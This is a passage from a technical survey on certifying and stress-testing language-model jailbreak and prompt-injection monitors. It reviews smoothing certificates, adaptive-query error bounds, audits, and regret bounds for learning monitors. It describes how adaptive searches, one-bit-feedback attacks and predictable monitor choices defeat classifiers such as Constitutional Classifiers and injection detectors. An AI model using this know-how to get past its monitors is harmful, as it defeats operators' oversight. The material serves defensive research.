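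Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't know the random seeds and can't adapt within a call by looking at the N noisy copies and changing the suffix before the vote. These assumptions are reasonable for most deployments, because users submit a prompt before SmoothLLM draws the noise and see only the final response. The attacker can still adapt between calls by trying one suffix after another and keeping the one that best withstands the noise. The certificate covers this attacker only if every suffix tried is (k, ε)-unstable.

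### When a strong attack fails

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied both upper and lower limits on the robustness of these defences. Strong attacks give an upper limit, because a successful attack proves that a defence is vulnerable. They improved a variant of GCG by making text split into tokens the same way during the search and the actual attack. This small change lowered the measured robustness of most deterministic defences by more than 30 percentage points. With 20-token suffixes and full access to the model, the improved attack left four such defences with 0% robustness on three open models, except for one result of 2%.

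The same attack did much worse against SmoothLLM and two other randomised defences, which kept between 62% and 88% robustness. Chen and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence that the defences are safe. Twenty tokens are enough to write "do not answer this question", which can change a safety detector's verdict from harmful to safe. So working suffixes probably exist, and the search fails to find them because the noise gives the same suffix a different score on each try. An attacker who searches better or writes the suffix by hand may do much better.

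They therefore calculated lower limits as well. Suppose a detector masks each token with probability β and averages its verdicts over many masked copies, where 1 means harmful. An attacker replaces d tokens in a harmful prompt that originally scored p. A masked copy hides all the replaced tokens with probability β^d, and in the worst case every other copy fools the detector. So

score after the attack ≥ p − (1 − β^d).

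With p = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 6, the guaranteed score is 1/4,096. To use this guarantee, the operator has to block any prompt for which even one masked copy in 4,096 looks harmful. An operator who estimated the score by sampling would need about 12,000 masked copies, all of them harmless-looking, to clear one prompt with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for a clean test of 12,000 attacks.

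Chen and colleagues certified a similar defence, which replaces tokens at random. With Llama-3-8B as the detector, the certificates covered suffixes of 6.41 tokens on average, whereas attackers in this literature commonly use 20 tokens. With GPT-4o, they covered an average of 2.02 replacements when the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the request.

A better detector couldn't improve much on the second figure, because changing one word turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", and a correct detector has to change its verdict. Chen and colleagues put the limit for a human judge at 2.12 replacements. An attacker can also rewrite every word of a request and keep its meaning, so counting edits is a poor way to describe attacks on language.

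### Every setting of one attack program

A certifier can also combine sampling with a worst case over attack settings. Attack programs have settings, such as the number of search steps, and the success rate under one combination may be much lower than under another. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) certifies a model against every combination in a finite list, for one attack program that may change each input by at most a fixed amount. It calls a model (α, ζ)-safe if the procedure has at most probability ζ of certifying the model when the attack's success rate under the worst combination is above α. Here α is the tolerated success rate and is unrelated to the α in SmoothLLM.

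The certifier runs the attack with each combination on a random sample of inputs. For each combination, it computes a p-value, an upper bound on the probability of seeing so few successes if the true success rate were above α. The model passes only if the largest p-value is at most ζ.

Jawad and colleagues had to divide their error level by the number of candidate monitors, but PROSAC needs no such correction. If a model is unsafe, at least one combination has a true success rate above α. To get a false certificate, the model must pass against that combination, which happens with probability at most ζ. Adding combinations doesn't raise this bound, because it only gives an unsafe model more chances to fail.

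Testing every combination of settings is slow, so PROSAC can search for the worst one instead. The certifier then uses a stricter pass mark, because the search may miss the worst combination, and has to assume that the p-value varies smoothly with the settings.

The tests covered nine image classifiers and 1,000 images, with α = 10% and ζ = 5%. With these values, a classifier passes only if the worst combination fools it on at most about 80 images. For the example monitor, the method could cover every setting of the rewriting program, but not an attacker who wrote a different program. The requests would still have to come from a fixed distribution.

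### An audit with public prompts

In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested whether six published defences work against jailbreaks written in ordinary language, such as role-play and invented scenarios. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, with some of their own added, and ran them on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. Together with a larger set of multi-turn conversations, this gave 13,800 records. For each defence, they wrote down the premise it relies on and predicted the results they would see if that premise were false.

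Without any defence, the prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time. Four models refused every prompt, Phi-4 complied with 24, and Granite 4.1 complied with 56.

| Defence | Premise that failed | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks the attack | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Removing a short suffix leaves a plain harmful request | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Masking words and having a model fill the gaps removes the attack | 10.7% |
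| Semantic smoothing | Paraphrasing removes the attack and keeps the meaning | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are statistically unusual text | 11.5% |
| Sequential monitor | Suspicion builds up over the turns of an attack | 42.1% (multi-turn attacks, so not comparable) |

SmoothLLM's noise fails because a role-play prompt means the same thing after a few typing errors. The prompt also has no suffix for Erase-and-Check to remove, and the attack's success rate was the same whether that defence erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Paraphrasing fails because a faithful paraphrase of a harmful story is still harmful. The perplexity test flagged nothing in 3,000 records because fluent prompts look like ordinary text.

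Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe. Their main example is Phi-4, where the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. The added noise might disrupt the model's refusals, but a 14-point rise on one model is weak evidence of harm, because the success rate on DeepSeek-r1 also rose from 0% to 11% under Erase-and-Check. Erase-and-Check only blocks prompts and so can't make a model comply more often. That increase must have come from something else in the runs, such as randomness in the model's answers or errors by the automated judge. The finding that none of the defences helped much on average is better supported.

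The attackers in this audit were static, which is the weakest type. They didn't know which defence was in place, didn't optimise against it, and mostly used prompts that anyone could have copied from the internet. Attackers who adapt to a published defence usually do better. The audit's results don't contradict the theorems about Erase-and-Check and SmoothLLM, because the prompts did not meet the theorems' conditions.

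Certificates remain true and useful for the attacks they cover. Kumar and colleagues cite a result in which a 20-token suffix reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to as low as 16%. Erase-and-Check with a good filter blocks that whole method of attack, including suffixes from search programs that nobody has written yet, which testing against known suffixes could not establish. The attacker has to switch to another method, which may be harder to automate. But the audit shows that switching can be as easy as copying a prompt from a forum, so a buyer needs to know which attacks a certificate covers as well as its percentage.

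### Arbitrary inputs and a simple concept

Instead of limiting the attacker's edits, *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows any inputs. It lets the monitor abstain and assumes that the correct labels follow a rule from a class that is simple in a precise sense.

The measure of simplicity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of rules shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Rules of the form "harmful if the score is above a threshold" have d = 1. They can label a single point either way, but given two different scores, they can't label the lower one harmful and the higher one safe. Linear rules on p features have d = p + 1.

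The learner first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from a distribution P. Nature then draws a batch of n test inputs from P, and the attacker, who knows h and everything else, replaces as many of them as desired. The learner sees the whole altered batch without labels and decides where to abstain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every batch the attacker could submit:

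- the learner misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the batch, and
- it would abstain on at most a fraction ε of the original test inputs,

where ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

The algorithm, Rejectron, searches for another rule in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the batch. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and searches again among the remaining inputs. It stops when no such rule exists.

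The error bound holds because Rejectron would have kept searching if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining inputs. In that case, the true rule would be a rule of the type Rejectron looks for, since it agrees with h on the training examples, which h fits perfectly. The limit on needless abstention holds because Rejectron never abstains on a training example, and the original test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

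Rejectron needs to see the whole batch. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows one error can repeat it endlessly, like the attacker who resends a missed variant to the example monitor. One copy looks normal, but thousands of copies in a batch create enough disagreement for Rejectron to abstain on them.

This guarantee needs a lot of data. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 5.9%. Reducing ε to 0.1% takes about 600 million labelled examples and a test batch of the same size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do better in general than a constant times √(d/n). An operator could use such a method to review a day's traffic, but not to monitor a chat, because a chat monitor has to decide on each prompt before the rest of the batch arrives.

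### One input at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers inputs that arrive one at a time instead of in a batch. In each of T rounds, an adaptive attacker either injects any input it chooses or allows one to be drawn from a clean distribution. The learner predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the true label. Mistakes count against the learner in every round, but abstentions count only on clean inputs.

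Thresholds show why abstention helps. Suppose the learner knows that a score of 0.2 is safe and 0.8 is harmful, and the attacker sends 0.5, which falls in the gap between them. A learner that has to guess can be wrong, and the attacker can repeat this forever by picking a point inside each new gap. This is why the Littlestone dimension, which determines the worst-case number of mistakes without abstention, is infinite for thresholds even though their VC dimension is 1. A learner that abstains inside the gap never makes a mistake. It abstains on at most 2 log T clean inputs on average, because a new clean input rarely falls in the gap once the learner has seen many others.

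For any class of VC dimension d, Goel and colleagues give a learner that makes at most d² log T mistakes and 6d needless abstentions on average over T rounds, however many inputs the attacker injects. Their method requires knowing the clean distribution. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) lowers these limits to d log(1 + T)/log(4/3) mistakes and two needless abstentions on average. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the limit on mistakes falls from about 1,380 to 480.

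Both learners keep track of the rules that still fit all the labels so far. Blanchard and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty with a number that starts at no more than (1 + T)^d and never falls below 1. The learner abstains if this number would stay large whichever of the two labels is correct. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the number larger, so a mistake always reduces the number by at least a quarter. The number can shrink by a quarter only so many times before it reaches 1, which limits how many mistakes the learner can make.

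If the learner doesn't know the clean distribution, the guarantee depends on whether the attacker adapts. Against oblivious attackers, Blanchard and colleagues limit mistakes and needless abstentions to order √(dT) each, and prove that no learner can do better in general. Against adaptive attackers, they need a further condition on the class. Linear rules on p features meet it, but the bound then includes a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T. With two features and a million rounds, that term is about 16 million if we ignore the constant, so the bound allows more mistakes than there are rounds.

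### Is "harmful request" a simple concept?

For a monitor, the label in these theorems would be "harmful" or "safe", and abstaining would mean blocking the prompt or passing it to a person. The theorems then require that harmfulness be a fixed function of the input and that this function come from a class with a small VC dimension, but both conditions are doubtful.

A question about a pathogen may be harmless from a vaccine researcher and dangerous from someone planning an attack. If both use the same words, no function of the text can label both requests correctly. The same problem arises when an attacker splits a request into individually harmless parts and spreads them over several conversations. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't cover a target that changes between training and testing, for example when a new law changes which content is illegal.

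The VC dimension is probably a bigger obstacle. People can put the same harmful request into another language, a code or a story, and the class has to contain a rule that labels all of these correctly. Nobody has shown that a small class contains such a rule. If the class has to be as rich as the set of functions a large neural network can compute, d is probably in the millions. When d and n are both one million, the error bound of Goldwasser and colleagues is above 100%.

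Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong on a fraction η of inputs, no learner can in general guarantee errors and needless abstentions below the order of √η. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, that is around 10%.

The sequential theorems also require feedback. The known-distribution learner of Goel and colleagues needs the true label whenever it predicts, though not when it abstains. But a monitor that lets a harmful request through usually doesn't receive the true label, and the attacker has no reason to report the error.

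## What an attacker learns from the monitor's answers

An attacker sees whether the live monitor blocks or answers each prompt. From each result, the attacker learns a little about where the monitor fails, which can lead to a prompt that works. A certifier also gives away information by reusing the same test prompts and reporting the results, and that information can make a certified figure wrong.

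### Counting the possible transcripts

Suppose a certifier draws n harmful requests at random and keeps them secret. A red team proposes attacks one at a time, each a method for rewriting any request. The certifier tries each attack on all n requests and gives a one-bit answer, such as whether the attack succeeded on more than 1% of them. The red team uses the answers so far to choose its next attack. After k answers, it names a final attack, and the certifier estimates that attack's success rate from the same n requests.

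For an attack fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true rate exceeds the measured rate by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). The inequality doesn't apply directly to the final attack, because the red team chose it using answers that depend on the sample. But k one-bit answers can form at most 2^k different transcripts, and a red team with a fixed strategy ends at one particular attack for each transcript. (If the red team flips coins, the argument works for each outcome of the flips.) So there are at most 2^k possible final attacks, and the list doesn't depend on the sample. By a union bound, the chance that the sample is misleading about any of them is at most 2^k · exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives

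t = √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With n = 10,000 requests, k = 1,000 answers and δ = 0.05, t is about 19 percentage points. If the red team had fixed 1,000 attacks in advance, the union bound would cover only those 1,000 and t would be about 2 points. The certifier would need about 700,000 requests to bring t down to 2 points against the adaptive red team. With the original 10,000 requests, t reaches 100 points after about 29,000 answers, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

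Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a general form of this argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If something goes wrong with probability at most β for every fixed choice, it goes wrong with probability at most 2^k · β for a choice made after seeing k bits.

The same count also applies to a developer who adapts by submitting one monitor after another to the same test. Suppose a developer has 1,000 detectors, each of which labels every prompt by a coin flip. The certifier tries them on 10,000 prompts, half of them attacks, and reports only whether each detector was right more than half the time. The developer reverses the labels of the detectors that weren't, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote is right on about 60% of the test prompts but only 50% of new ones.

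This example adapts one from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014). The example's error of 10 points is about half the 19 that the bound allows, so the bound is not extremely loose. The developer also adapted only once, since all 1,000 detectors existed before the first answer.

The bound improves a lot if nearly all the answers are the same. If the certifier stops after the tenth "yes", at most ten of the 1,000 answers can be "yes". That leaves about 3 × 10^23 possible transcripts instead of 10^301, and t falls from 19 points to 5. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a method called SparseValidate. It suits testing a good monitor, because most attacks fail and so most answers are "no".

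### Answering with noise

A certifier may want to report success rates instead of single bits, but reporting the plain average each time works badly. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) gives the error after k adaptive questions on a sample of size n as order √(k/n), so for a fixed error, the number of questions can grow only in proportion to n.

Dwork and colleagues' 2014 paper showed that a certifier can answer roughly n² adaptive questions by adding a little random noise to each answer. The argument has three steps:

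1. The noise is large enough that replacing any one test prompt barely changes the probability of any answer. This property is called differential privacy, and computer scientists developed it to protect people whose records are in a database.
2. Anything the red team computes from the answers has the same property, including its next attack.
3. An attack that depends so little on any one test prompt can't fit the sample closely, so its measured success rate is close to its true rate.

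Adding noise makes each answer slightly less accurate, but the errors build up much more slowly. To answer 100 times as many questions with the same accuracy, a certifier needs about ten times as many test prompts if it adds noise and 100 times as many if it doesn't. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later improved the bounds.

The sample sizes in the early proofs are too large for most certifiers, though. Dwork and colleagues also give a method for a red team that asks many questions at a time but changes its plans only r times. The method requires 1,156 · r · ln(12/β)/τ² test prompts, where τ is the tolerated error and β is the chance of a worse error on any one question. For r = 10, τ = 5 percentage points and β = 0.05, that is about 25 million prompts. A certifier who knows when the red team changes its plans could draw new prompts each time instead, and would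 need about 16,000 in total. New prompts cost almost nothing if a program writes them, so replacing the test set is usually the better choice. Noise would be more useful for tests written by experts, but those tests tend to be too small for it.

Better methods can't get far beyond n² questions. Hardt and Ullman had shown that efficient methods fail at around n³, and Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered this to around n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. This result relies on a standard cryptographic assumption. They also prove the same limit without that assumption, even for methods with unlimited computing power, when each case has around n² yes-or-no attributes.

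Their proof constructs an opponent who works out which cases are in the sample, then asks a question on which those cases differ from the rest. It adapts a technique for catching pirates, in which a television company gives each subscriber's stream its own watermarks, compares a pirated copy with them, and cuts off the subscribers who leaked it. In the proof, the sampled cases correspond to the leaking subscribers.

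Some methods can answer exponentially many questions, but their running time grows with the number of possible data points, and there are far too many possible prompts for these methods to be practical. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) still described the limit for general methods as essentially tight.

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that the answers must contain real randomness if the opponent has unlimited computing power. Such an opponent can list every sample consistent with the answers so far, then ask a question for which any accurate answer rules out a fixed share of the list. This defeats any deterministic method after about n log n questions. Against opponents with realistic computing power, a certifier can use pseudorandom noise generated from the sample.

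### Random samples of live traffic

Operators also rely on samples after deployment, for example by having people review a random 1% of conversations. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, asked whether such a sample stays representative if whoever sends the items can see which ones are sampled.

Sampling can fail completely if the attacker learns whether each item was sampled before sending the next. Suppose each item has a score between 0 and 1 that the attacker controls. The attacker first sends an item with a score of 0.5. If the operator samples it, the attacker makes all later scores higher, and if not, lower. The attacker repeats this with each new item, setting its score to the midpoint of the remaining range. At the end, the sampled items are exactly the lowest-scoring ones in the stream. With a 1% sample of 10,000 items, the reviewers see only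 the 100 items with the lowest scores.

This attack needs extremely fine control, because each step halves the range. After 10,000 steps, the scores have thousands of digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a moderately larger sample is safe if the operator cares about a limited list of categories. For reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of fixed size as traffic arrives, a sufficient size is

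2(ln |R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²,

where |R| is the number of categories and ε is the largest acceptable error in any category's share. With a million categories, ε = 5 points and δ = 0.05, this is about 14,000 items. The number doesn't depend on how long the stream is or how the attacker adapts.

Against a static attacker, the VC dimension replaces ln |R|, up to a constant. The difference matters for rich classes of rules. Under the ln |R| formula, a sample would need nearly nine billion items to be representative for every classifier that a network with a million 16-bit weights could express. *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (2023) connects the extra cost of adaptive attackers to online learnability, which the Littlestone dimension measures. The halving attack uses the same method that forces a learner of thresholds to make endless mistakes when it isn't allowed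 to abstain.

### A correct estimate of a weak system

These methods let a certifier say that an attack's measured success rate is close to its true rate, even if the red team chose the attack after seeing earlier results, but they don't lower the true rate. If an attacker found a variant that the example monitor misses, a certifier who tested it would correctly report that the variant works every time.

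A monitor also can't add noise to its answers the way the certifier can. Two percentage points of noise in a reported success rate do little harm, but a monitor has to block or allow each prompt, and random errors in its verdicts would block harmless prompts or let harmful ones through.

No theorem here limits how far live verdicts can help an attacker, so the evidence on that question comes from experiments.

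### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The broadest experiment is *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, in which Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. They used four families of attack:

- **Gradient-based attacks** use the GCG search method.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on the scores its attempts receive.
- **Search** has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts so far.
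- **Human red-teaming** took the form of an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains the model to resist known attacks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

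The other ten mainly target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. This table compares a fixed attack template with the adaptive search attack for seven of them, on two underlying models:

| Defence | Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed → adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
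| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

In the GPT-5 Mini column, the fixed template never worked, even with no defence, so it couldn't show whether any of these defences helped. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which the search attack raised to 96%.

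Successful attacks were also fast, typically needing between 13 and 46 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 38 and 110 on GPT-5 Mini. The search received extensive feedback, including the agent's output and the detectors' confidence scores.

Some defences helped. Spotlighting reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. PIGuard reduced the rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

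People did better than the search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries. The best contestant among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Yet most submissions failed. In one scenario with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON thus cut the average success rate there by 96%, but contestants still found 69 successful injections against it across the models in the contest.

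Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences with near-zero reported attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. They think automated attacks are a necessary but not sufficient test, and that human testers should know the details of the defence. In their view, an evaluation can never prove robustness and can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". This is right for claims about every attacker, but a failed attack can still support a narrower claim about attackers with the same skills, access and time.

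### People against Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers is probably the most thoroughly red-teamed monitor with a public record. The AI company Anthropic built it to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifiers check prompts and answers, and Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block.

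Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that obtained detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the prototype (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody succeeded, and no participant got more than six of the ten answers in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

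One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but the cause was a software error that sent up to 128 more tokens of text after the classifier had flagged the answer. A certificate for the classifier alone would not have covered that failure.

The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people got past at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days. Then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

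In the earlier test, 183 people were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. If each had an independent 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, as in the public demo, there would have been a 58% chance that none of them found one. The systems and questions differed, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that their failure to find a universal jailbreak was weak evidence that none existed, and better evidence that few people could find one in the time they had.

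Anthropic notes that the demo was easier to attack than a real system would be in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in practice it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses.

A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), checks each answer together with its prompt and also uses signals from inside the model. Red teams from outside Anthropic, including teams from the British and American governments, tested versions of it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours uncovered no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries. That rate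 describes what those testers found, not the chance that the next attacker's query will succeed.

### An automated attack with one bit per query

In most deployments, attackers don't see a classifier's confidence score, only whether it blocked the prompt. Nasr and colleagues thought this would seriously weaken automated attacks, because a search that gets only yes-or-no answers can't measure its progress and becomes essentially random.

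In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, showed that this was wrong. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that learns only whether the classifier blocked each input. It found universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5:

| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5 input classifier |
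|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Approximate cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score on unseen questions | 25.5% (68% with further prompting) | 75.6% |
| Average of the best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% (80.4% with further prompting) | 94.3% |

The scores measure how much of the required technical detail the answers contained, not how often attacks succeeded. Without the attack, the average score against Constitutional Classifiers was 0%. The jailbreaks worked on questions that the search had not used, so overfitting to a few test questions can't explain the results. The estimates were sound and showed that the classifiers were vulnerable.

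The 660,000 verdicts contain at most 660,000 bits, or about 80 kilobytes. That was enough to defeat a classifier against which thousands of hours of human effort had produced one known universal jailbreak. The attack used about twice as many queries as the 339 participants in Anthropic's demo combined, but a program can send them with little human effort.

The cost in the table does not include the months UK AISI spent developing the attack. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with UK AISI's help. The cost also leaves out the effect of bans, because the accounts used were exempt from them. On an ordinary account, so many blocked prompts would probably have led to a ban, at least from OpenAI. UK AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries as well as judging each query alone.

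The result shows that block-or-allow answers can give an attacker enough information for an attack. It doesn't show that an ordinary user could have carried out this one for $330. Both companies have since added protections against it, and the attack's inventors expect that improving the classifiers alone may not be enough.

### Hiding scores and verdicts

Hiding the classifier's score probably makes attacks slower. The search attack, which had access to scores, usually beat detectors on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a few dozen queries, while the attack on Constitutional Classifiers needed hundreds of thousands without them. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the missing scores, because Constitutional Classifiers may also be a much stronger monitor. An operator loses little by hiding scores, since ordinary users don't need them.

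Keeping the design of a defence secret may not help much. MELON relies on a second prompt that attackers aren't supposed to know about. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, compared with 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

Hiding the model's replies made even less difference in a small test. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* gave an automated attacker ten attempts at each of 100 harmful behaviours on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. With no defence, the attacker succeeded on 72 behaviours when it could read the replies and 70 when it was told only that each attempt had failed. With the layered defence, the figures were 48 and 41. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a test this small could easily miss a real effect of ten points.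 Most of the attacker's gain came from having more attempts, and ten attempts gave it little chance to learn from the replies, so hiding them might matter more in a longer search.

If an operator hid enough information, attackers might practise on a different system and reuse the attacks that succeeded there. But in the same study, only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when replayed once against Llama behind the same defence.

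An operator can't fully hide the verdict, because a user who receives the forbidden help can see that the attempt worked if they're able to check it. Someone with no training in chemistry may not be able to tell a correct synthesis from a plausible wrong one, and would learn less from each answer than the participants in Anthropic's demo learned from the grader. This limit doesn't protect against experts, or against an attacker who only needs to know whether the classifier blocked a prompt.

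A certifier can withhold answers much more freely than the operator of a live monitor, who has to answer every prompt and can only limit how many prompts each attacker sends. With 10,000 secret requests, giving 1,000 one-bit answers allows an error of 19 percentage points, while giving a single pass-or-fail answer before the final attack allows only 1.4.

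## Regret bounds for a monitor that keeps learning

An operator can learn from attacks, just as an attacker learns from the monitor's verdicts. Suppose an operator has ten monitors with different weaknesses and can switch between them from one prompt to the next. Nobody knows in advance which one will do best. Online learning lets the operator do almost as well as the best of the ten, whatever prompts arrive. Unlike a sampling bound, this guarantee doesn't need a fixed distribution of prompts, so it still holds when attackers respond to the monitor.

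### External regret and Hedge

Each prompt is one round. A monitor has a loss of 1 if it allows a harmful prompt or blocks a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. The learner is the program that chooses which monitor to use. Its external regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single monitor on the same prompts:

regret = Σ ℓ_t(i_t) − min over i of Σ ℓ_t(i),

where ℓ_t(i) is the loss of monitor i in round t and i_t is the monitor the learner used. If the learner made 400 errors and the best monitor would have made 350, the regret is 50.

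The standard algorithm is Freund and Schapire's Hedge, a randomised form of weighted majority voting:

1. Give each of the N monitors a weight of 1.
2. When a prompt arrives, draw a monitor with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its verdict.
3. Find out the loss of every monitor on that prompt, including those not used.
4. Multiply each monitor's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is its loss and η is the learning rate. Then return to step 2.

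*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) states that Hedge's expected regret is at most √((T ln N)/2) when η = √(8 ln N / T). For N = 10 monitors and T = 10,000 rounds, η is 0.043, so each error reduces a monitor's weight by about 4%. The bound is about 107 extra errors. If the best monitor makes 300 errors, Hedge makes at most 407 on average.

The proof follows the sum of the weights, W:

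1. W starts at N. If Hedge's expected loss in a round is p, that round multiplies W by at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). After T rounds, W is at most N · e^(−ηL + Tη²/8), where L is Hedge's expected total loss.
2. The best monitor, with total loss L*, still has a weight of e^(−ηL*), and W can't be smaller than one of its parts.
3. Combining these and taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The chosen η makes the two terms equal, and they add up to √((T ln N)/2).

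*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a version with a larger constant in the same way. No step depends on where the prompts come from, so the bound still holds if an attacker knows the algorithm, all the monitors and their current weights, and chooses each prompt after seeing every earlier verdict.

The bound also grows slowly. It rises from 107 to 186 extra errors with 1,000 monitors instead of ten. With ten monitors over a million rounds, it is 1,073, or about one error per 1,000 prompts. These figures bound the average over Hedge's random draws. In the original example, the actual number is at most about 230 with 95% probability.

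### When every monitor fails

Suppose all ten monitors miss the same variant, and an attacker sends it 10,000 times. Every attack succeeds, yet Hedge has zero regret because it makes the same number of errors as each monitor.

A regret bound therefore limits the learning monitor's errors only when combined with a limit on the best monitor's errors. The certifier can calculate the 107 in advance, but the best monitor's errors depend on attacks that haven't happened yet. Good results on old jailbreaks don't guarantee a limit on those errors, for the same reasons that a sampling bound doesn't.

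The operator could add more monitors, since the bound depends on their number N only through ln N. A million monitors would raise it to only 263. But the operator has to run all of them on every prompt, and the additional monitors help only if at least one of them withstands the attacks. It is unclear how often a single prompt can defeat many different monitors. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, so their results don't show this.

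### Hiding the current choice

The random draw in Hedge is essential. Suppose there are ten attacks and ten monitors, and each monitor misses exactly one attack, different from those the others miss. A deterministic learner always uses the monitor with the fewest errors so far, breaking ties by a fixed rule. An attacker who knows this can work out which monitor comes next and send the attack it misses. After 10,000 rounds, all 10,000 attacks have succeeded, while any single monitor would have missed only 1,000, so the regret is 9,000.

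No other deterministic rule solves this problem. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* proves this with two options, which here could be a monitor that allows everything and one that blocks everything. The attacker predicts the learner's verdict and sends a harmful prompt if the verdict will be "allow" and a harmless one if it will be "block". The learner is wrong in all T rounds, while one of the two monitors is wrong in at most T/2. So a deterministic learner can't guarantee fewer than twice as many errors as the best monitor.

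Against Hedge, the ten attacks succeed at most 1,107 times on average. Only one monitor is wrong in each round, so the best monitor makes at most 1,000 errors, and Hedge adds at most 107. The attacker may know the weights but must not see which monitor is drawn before choosing the prompt. The same condition applies to the example monitor's key.

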